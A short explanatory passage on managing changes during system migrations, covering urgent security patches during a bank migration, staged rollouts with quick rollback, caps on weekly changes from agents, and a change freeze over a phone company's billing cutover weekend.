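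A bank can usually postpone a migration by a month, but it may have to patch a security flaw within days because attackers may already know about it. If the flaw is in a program that the bank is migrating, the team has to fix both versions and rerun the comparison before continuing the migration.

Owners can reduce the risk by releasing each change to a small group first and making sure they can quickly undo it. They can also limit how many changes go live each week, even if the agents have more ready. Over the cutover weekend, the phone company's change board should hold back all changes except urgent security fixes. If the bills are wrong on Monday, the team will have far fewer possible causes to investigate.
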